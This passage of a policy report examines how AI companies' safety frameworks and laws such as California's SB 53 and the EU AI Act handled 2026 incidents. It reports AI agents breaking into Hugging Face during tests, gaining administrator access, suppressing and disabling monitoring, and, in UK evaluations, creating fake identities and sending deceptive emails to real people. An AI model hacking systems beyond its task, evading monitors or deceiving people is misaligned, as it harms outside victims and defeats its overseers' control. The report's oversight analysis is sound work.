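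OpenAI's framework covered such testing only in part. Its requirement for safeguards against misuse before external deployment did not apply here. It also required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment, but the published table of requirements doesn't make clear whether an evaluation counts as deployment. Security controls did apply to a High model during development, so either OpenAI broke its promise to meet that standard or the standard was too weak to contain the model.

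OpenAI's account suggests that the company had stronger safeguards on its released models than on its internal testing. After retrospective tests, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the breach. The company didn't yet monitor every internal evaluation in which a model could use tools.

A more serious charge is that OpenAI continued development after reaching Critical, the level at which it had promised to halt. In July, three policy specialists told Nolan that the breach appeared to meet the definition of Critical. OpenAI didn't answer her question about this but said it was conducting a thorough review.

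Johnson, one of the three, acknowledged a loophole. The definition refers to finding flaws "of all severity levels", and it isn't clear that the models had found the most severe kind. But the other condition, a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, doesn't depend on severity. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face wasn't a "hardened" target or that the attack wasn't novel, and the threshold doesn't define either word.

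In September OpenAI called Astra the first model it was designating as Critical, so it had not given that rating to the unreleased research model that it says was mainly responsible for the breach. OpenAI says Astra had no part in the breach. It may have had good reasons for not rating the research model Critical, but it hasn't published an argument comparable to the one it gave for Astra. It therefore remains unverified whether OpenAI followed the halt rule for the one model known to have done serious damage.

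Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic no longer promised to pause, so its plan did not commit it to stopping work after such an incident.

### Whether OpenAI followed its rules on Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra was closer to what its framework describes. The company announced that the model might be Critical the day after reaching that conclusion. It paused some work on Astra, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and said it would let government agencies and selected safety organisations test it.

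It counts in OpenAI's favour that it quickly announced a doubtful result, which outsiders could not have discovered without access to Astra. The designation on 1 September also brought restrictions that customers would notice. At first only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI warned other users that safety checks might interrupt legitimate work. However, a Critical rating also has some commercial value because it advertises how powerful a model is.

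Yet the rule that requires a halt never forced one. Between 7 August and 1 September Astra had no formal rating, so the rule didn't clearly apply, and OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Four days before it rated Astra as Critical, OpenAI restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra. By the time of the rating, it had already judged the safeguards sufficient for release, so the rule was satisfied on the first day it applied.

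A company that was preparing well would do this, but so would one that was delaying an inconvenient rating until it no longer had consequences. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to see the standard for Critical safeguards and know when OpenAI adopted it. In September, OpenAI described many of its safeguards, but not a standard that others could check them against. Designating Astra under the 2025 framework wasn't a breach, because OpenAI had only said that it expected to update the text first. But it had foreseen needing better rules by then and didn't have them ready.

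### What the pauses responded to

OpenAI paused work several times that summer, for different reasons. Immediately after the breach, it paused the use of frontier models in its research systems wherever the models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. The company took these steps in response to the breach, and no capability threshold required them.

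The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also followed the breach, and OpenAI said in September that the purpose was to strengthen its training systems. The company has been less clear about what prompted the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed that its new measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach, but part of a broader tightening of standards. On the same day, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the breach and the evidence about Astra.

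The restrictions on Astra itself are easier to attribute to the framework, because OpenAI announced them together with the finding that the model might be Critical. But the breach may have influenced them too. Axios reports that on 19 July, in a separate test, a model from Astra's family gained administrator access inside OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI knew about this at the time, it had a practical reason to worry about Astra almost three weeks before it cited the framework.

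Before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI had also paused internal use of the model whose misaligned actions led it to build a new monitor. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a forum post, criticises the company for announcing the pause only after it was over, when staff had been using the model again for several weeks. Pausing was sensible, and OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing it at all, but outsiders had no chance to question the decision to resume.

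GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of a plan that may have worked. OpenAI cancelled its release in September after tests found increased deception. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for deception, but if a model is rated High or Critical in another area, the company must show that its safeguards would hold even if the model tended to undermine them. That would be hard to show for a deceptive model with Astra's hacking skills. OpenAI may have cancelled the release because of this requirement, or because another scandal would have been very damaging after the events of that summer.

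The autumn provided few new tests of whether companies would keep a promise to stop. Anthropic openly acknowledged missing part of its alignment goal for 1 October. OpenAI had set no deadline for its rewritten framework. In November, Ajeya Cotra suggested that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research, but Anthropic had not promised to stop if it did.

### Did the plans work?

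Supporters of frameworks can point out that companies did stop. OpenAI delayed its most valuable upcoming model, held back its largest training run and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had defined Critical in its framework before Astra existed, so staff didn't have to argue from scratch about whether the model was dangerous. Successes are also harder to see than failures, because there is no incident to report when a framework leads a company to fix a problem before anything happens.

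Critics can reply that the most disruptive stops came after a break-in that the victim detected and announced first. Before that, OpenAI's staff had seen warnings for more than a month and let the work continue. The framework's thresholds were of limited help because they concern a model's capabilities, and the warnings were about what agents were already doing. Hidden successes don't clearly favour the companies either, since failures can stay hidden too. The public might have learned much less about this failure if the agents had broken into a company that didn't notice.

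If frameworks drive decisions, companies should stop in response to test results, even if nothing has gone wrong. If outside pressure drives them, stops should cluster after public incidents. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 fit the first prediction, though as far as outsiders can tell, they delayed nothing. OpenAI's expensive pauses fit the second. The Astra restrictions fit both, because the test results arrived within weeks of the breach.

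On this evidence, frameworks have worked best when the safeguards were nearly ready and following the rules was fairly cheap. Nobody has shown that a framework alone can make a company accept a long and expensive stop. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since tests found the problem before customers had the model. But the cancellation came two months after the breach, while OpenAI was under investigation. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August and that other states had asked it to preserve its documents.

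## Plans that the law requires

Until 2026, an AI company that ignored its own framework risked little more than bad publicity. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January of that year, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The European Union enforces similar duties with much larger fines, and New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own. But officials enforcing a company's framework can enforce only what it contains, and in California the company still decides most of that.

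SB 53 is a more modest successor to SB 1047, an earlier and tougher bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after the technology industry objected. SB 1047 had a section on third-party audits, which Wiener left out of SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

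### Who SB 53 covers and what it treats as catastrophic

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

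Only large developers need a framework. Smaller ones must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the section on fines mentions only large developers. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train a very capable model without having a framework or facing a fine under this law.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do one of three things in that incident:

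- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. A framework that dealt only with harm on OpenAI's scale would miss many disasters that California's law covers.

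In other respects the definition is narrow. It covers only single incidents, so a thousand separate attacks that each did $5 million in damage would not count, despite totaling $5 billion. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, so the definition might not cover a gang directing a model step by step to shut down a power grid. The law also excludes falls in share value, and harm from information already available in a similar form from sources other than AI models. It sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so companies have to judge that themselves.

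### What a framework must contain

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, security for unreleased model weights, responses to incidents, and internal governance. The developer must also explain how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it deals with models that might get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use.

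The law is therefore well suited to addressing dangers that arise before release. But it requires only that the framework describe how the company "approaches" each subject, so a few careful sentences on each might be enough to comply. It sets no thresholds, doesn't specify how strong safeguards must be and doesn't require a promise to pause.

A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement partly addresses the complaint by Stelling and colleagues that companies had weakened commitments without clear reasons. But it doesn't stop a company from weakening them, and a company could apparently act under a changed framework for a few weeks before publishing it.

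A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation to the attorney general. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

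### Why the Hugging Face breach didn't have to be reported

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
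2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the most dangerous model in California, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first category until someone was hurt.

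The state said the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This largely follows from the first three categories, since nobody is known to have been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth category is harder to apply. In early October OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This is close to what the fourth category describes, but the duty to report would also depend on whether the agents had used deception and whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company judges this first, and it has reasons to decide that it need not report.

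Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself called in August for a broader rule in SB 53. The company asked for the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, a description that closely fits the breach.

### Whether a duty to keep promises makes companies promise less

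Each specific promise in a framework gives the attorney general something to sue over. The state can fine a company that promises to test every new model for resistance to shutdown and then skips one test. It would struggle to prove a violation if the company had promised only to test models "as appropriate", so a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording.

Companies can also put their more demanding promises in a document other than the one the law requires. OpenAI says that its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach, and that its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices meet legal requirements. If only the governance framework counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the state may be unable to fine OpenAI for departing from the Preparedness Framework. The rule on misleading statements limits this loophole, because it covers any claim a developer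 makes, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk.

About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The timing is only weak evidence for the theory that legal duties discourage promises, because Anthropic gave other reasons for the change and had already written a separate framework to comply with the California law.

The effect is probably modest. A company must cover all ten subjects, and it has to publicly justify any material weakening of its framework, which groups like SaferAI can respond to by lowering its rating. The framework must also describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a good practice at one company may put some pressure on the others to adopt it.

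The fines are small, too. A company that makes 50 exact promises and has a 4% chance of breaking each one in a year should expect two violations a year, costing at most $2 million. Even for a company with annual revenue of only $500 million, that is 0.4% of revenue. Fines this small give a company little reason either to delete promises or to keep expensive ones. The publicity of a lawsuit probably matters more to a large company than the fine.

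A legislature can largely remove the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum that every framework must meet, since a company can't then reduce its legal exposure by going below it. The European code of practice partly does this.

### Europe's more detailed requirements

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". The term covers large effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely. Unlike California's definition, it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, companies that offer such models in the EU have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

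The code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet these duties. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

A signatory's framework must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, describe the safeguards for each tier, estimate when future models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and assign responsibility within the company. Under the code, signatories also agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable, a rule that SB 53 lacks. This is a commitment to pause, though the company still writes the criteria for acceptable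 risk.

The public sees much less of this than in California. Signatories give their full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They only have to publish summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code also calls for independent evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find anyone suitable. Outsiders may therefore know that a company has a European framework without knowing whether its tiers are strict.

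Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face looks much more likely to be reportable under this scheme than under SB 53, although it is less clear how the rules apply to an unreleased research model.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times the Californian maximum for a single violation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the AI Office has used these powers, because it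 can question a company without announcing it, although a fine would be much more visible.

### New York, Illinois and the audit laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents to state officials. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as harmonising with SB 53 instead of adding to a patchwork of state laws. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced two stricter features, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

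From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to get an independent audit of their compliance every year, according to a November summary by Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. Neither of the other two state laws requires this. An annual audit could find a broken promise that no employee or journalist had noticed. But the audit checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a vague one could pass easily.

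In September 2026 Newsom signed two Californian laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law appears to make audits compulsory. Despite its headline, CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes only standards and a registry, and in November the state published recommendations to make independent testing mandatory.

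| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | What the public sees | Independent audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations. Framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Framework and model reports, with redactions | None | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents. Code signatories also write a framework with measurable tiers | Summaries, where necessary | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
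| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Framework | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers (exact limits unconfirmed) | Framework, incident reports | Unconfirmed | Every year from 2028 | Unconfirmed |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors and verification organisations | Standards and registration | Registry of auditors | Apparently no duty to have one | Unconfirmed |

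### What the first year of SB 53 has shown

Under SB 53, companies must publish their frameworks on their own websites but don't have to file them with the state, so there is no official list showing which companies have failed to publish one.

Nobody outside the government yet knows how many critical incidents developers reported in 2026, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary, but it will be anonymous and aggregated. A low number in the first summary wouldn't necessarily mean that few serious events occurred, because many don't meet the definition of a critical incident.

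The best-documented allegation of a breach comes from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also assessed the Seoul commitments. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that the group accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 commits it to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattack, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to give each risk a level from one to three. The Midas Project says OpenAI published no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI denies breaking the law. It rated these models under its Preparedness Framework instead, which has no separate category for loss of control.

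The Midas Project has a reasonable case under the statute. When a large developer releases a new model, it has to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, along with the results. If OpenAI assigned the levels privately, it may have left out results it had to summarise. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to follow its own framework. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its Preparedness Framework ratings are equivalent to those levels, but this argument is stronger for cyberattack and weapons than for loss of control. For manipulation, it may have a different defence, because SB 53 doesn't list manipulation as a catastrophic risk.

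The dispute also shows that developers have an incentive to promise less. OpenAI is open to this accusation because it promised three numbered levels for four named risks. If it had promised only to "consider" those risks, the Midas Project would have had much less to check.

On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The two reported claims rest on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it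 had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

The older laws may be more useful to the state. Under them, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, whereas SB 53 provides for fines. The unfair practices claim also doesn't depend on 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But its penalties are only $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 400 violations to match the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and it points to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July. No court had ruled by late November.

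*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group ARI before the law took effect, argued that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law, because it has no systematic check on compliance. Events in 2026 mostly support this prediction. A watchdog group compared OpenAI's documents with the company's framework, and the victim announced the breach before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

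Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to collect evidence before governments write stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that regulating early may entrench bad policies, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives the state ways to check their claims. The report concludes that California still needs better capacity to evaluate models, more information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research. It also identifies choices the state has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be. One of its writers now works at Anthropic and one of its advisers at OpenAI, but both finished their work on the report before they moved.

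*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market research institute AEI, also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason not to write benchmark scores into a statute, but a weaker reason not to widen the definition of an incident, since a duty to report stolen weights wouldn't go out of date with the next model. The case for collecting evidence first also depends on the state receiving that evidence, which the narrow definition prevents.

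California's November recommendations address several of these gaps. Newsom's panel of four experts proposed that the state set baseline standards for all large developers, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also recommended a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees, and licences for auditors that the state could revoke if they lack independence, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies. A METR employee had told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories that hire them. The recommendations, including an emergency power to shut models down, need legislation to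 become binding, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

### Federal bills and the fate of state laws

Congress had passed no comparable law by late November 2026, and the federal government relied mainly on voluntary measures such as its accord with six technology companies. Members of Congress introduced two bills in July. According to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026), the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require transparency, independent evaluation and incident reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

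Anthropic has been showing legislators its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would build on a policy framework from June that covers developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their AI research spending exceeds $1 billion a year. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up whose revenue is too low for SB 53's test. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review the developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours.

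Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and the department would need to persuade a federal judge. The draft would prohibit every other federal agency from suspending a model. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risks a company has to plan for, whereas the draft also uses them to limit when the government can intervene.

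Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This condition removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but evaluators that want to be hired again would still be under some pressure to give favorable results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

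The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. In exchange, it would require outside evaluation nationwide, which California and New York don't yet do. But those states could no longer fill gaps like the one the Hugging Face breach exposed. Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its own bill is consistent with that position only if it counts as strong.

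Supporters of a single national law think that differing state rules do more harm than good. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute on a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must replace state laws because a patchwork is costly and confusing. So far the states have mostly avoided a patchwork by copying California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of laws up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had passed. If Illinois's audits or California's recommendations make state laws diverge, the argument for a single law will become stronger.

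President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, but an order can't repeal a state law. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too. He thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. The law already allows for one. It doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can accept compliance with equally strict federal rules on incident reporting. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, so the state may strengthen its law before Congress decides whether to replace it.

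## What national governments have adopted

California's SB 53 requires companies to plan for catastrophe, while the state mainly receives their reports and sues violators. A government's own plan commits officials to act, which might mean testing models, keeping weapons under human control, or answering a call from another country whose networks an AI system has broken into.

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Its 28 signatories included the US, the UK, China, South Korea and India, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi puts more weight on "industry-led voluntary measures".

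Since the Bletchley summit, governments have written strategies that set aims for the whole administration and risk registers that list possible disasters. Some have opened institutes to test models. The US has also made voluntary agreements with companies and agreed on a diplomatic channel with China.

### The American strategy

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The 28-page plan includes more than 90 federal actions, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the plan treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative.

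The plan addresses some catastrophic risks, but preventing a catastrophe is at most a secondary aim. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It also recommends research into controlling AI systems. But most of the plan's actions are recommendations to agencies and have no deadline. In testimony to Congress in January 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, summarized the plan as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology (Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*).

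The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, is much more concrete. It gives the Secretary of War 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and requires the directive to be reviewed every year. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists further requirements, including a classified annex within 90 days, and reports that agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, unless the agency head grants a waiver of up to a year.

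NSPM-11 names officials, actions and dates, which shows that the US government can write a concrete plan when it wants to. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the use of AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), adds that the systems must be "robust, steerable, controllable". This requirement is relevant to catastrophic risk because a military system that its operators can't control could kill a great many people. But the memorandum covers the government's own systems, and would be little help if a commercial model escaped from its developer.

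In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, by 1 April 2026. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require wargames on how AGI could cause a national security crisis, along with "preparedness plans detailing governmental response strategies". The Action Plan mostly lacks this kind of planned government response to a specific disaster. It is unconfirmed whether Congress adopted the amendment, or what the steering committee has produced.

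### A review that the public can't read

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on testing models before release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified benchmarks of a model's hacking ability, and its director decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government early access, so that defenders have time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the model.

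The signed executive order gives the government access for up to 30 days. A draft in May allowed up to 90, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR.

Major developers agreed to a detailed framework at the White House in August, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers state-of-the-art closed-source models that present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it does not clearly define either condition. Several kinds of officials carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge. The framework does not appear to cover models whose weights anyone can download,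 including the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

During the 30-day review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it. This provision is stronger than those in most company frameworks and would reduce the risk from internal deployment, at least until the review ends.

The framework's main weakness is that it requires no action if a model performs badly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) states that the June order doesn't authorise any mandatory licensing or clearance. Officials could warn or privately pressure a developer, but they couldn't use the order to block a release.

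Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes heavy regulation, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The two want very different policies, but both dislike the secrecy. Like the companies, the government has good reason to hide the details of its tests, but it has much less reason to hide which kinds of model it reviews and how it responds to a bad result.

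### One accord with two names

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that he published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. News reports also call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives that name as the title of the agreement Trump posted as the Accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also uses that name and lists the same signatories.

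The accord is two pages long. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models don't hack systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
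4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the wording on hacking follows the summer's disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The first layer would apply to a case like the Hugging Face breach, which a rule limited to public releases would not cover. But the accord does not require a company to stop work if an auditor finds a serious problem. It creates no legal duties, though Trump described it as morally binding.

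At first the accord had no deadlines either, but on 3 December the companies agreed on dates with the administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board committee to review compliance by then. The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not how good the auditor is or what it finds, because the companies didn't promise in the accord to publish the audits.

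The accord contains almost no plan for government action, since it commits the companies to act and the state only to encourage them. The administration has a body that could do more. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and said it would consult AI companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026)). Members this senior could get agencies to act quickly, but no published document yet commits the force to a particular response to a particular event.

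The Justice Department has its own task force, which is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six tasks for it, such as coordinating investigations and recommending enforcement priorities. The tasks mostly concern people who misuse AI, including foreign states and criminal groups. They might also cover a company whose model broke into another company's systems, since the department's memorandum mentions corporate actors engaged in unlawful conduct.

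### The British institute

The UK opened the first government institute for testing frontier models in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its technical specialists test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Because the state does this testing itself, the institute is closer to a government plan than a strategy that recommends testing. But it depends on companies for voluntary access and has no legal power to stop a release.

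The institute's tests have also gone wrong, as OpenAI's did. Nolan reports that in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safety classifiers. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. It is now building network controls and live monitoring. Governments that test models to prevent a catastrophe therefore need containment plans too, as companies do.

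The UK's National Risk Register covers AI less than one might expect from the institute's work. The register describes a reasonable worst-case scenario for events such as a pandemic or an electricity grid failure, and rates that scenario's likelihood and impact. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure that can make emergencies more likely. The 2025 edition dealt with sudden emergencies, and the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks, including AI.

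This classification is reasonable for disinformation or lost jobs, which build up gradually. It works much less well for an AI system that escapes and attacks infrastructure, which would be a sudden emergency. Officials could partly cover this scenario under cyberattack, but their worst case for a cyberattack probably assumes a human attacker who can be deterred, arrested or bargained with.

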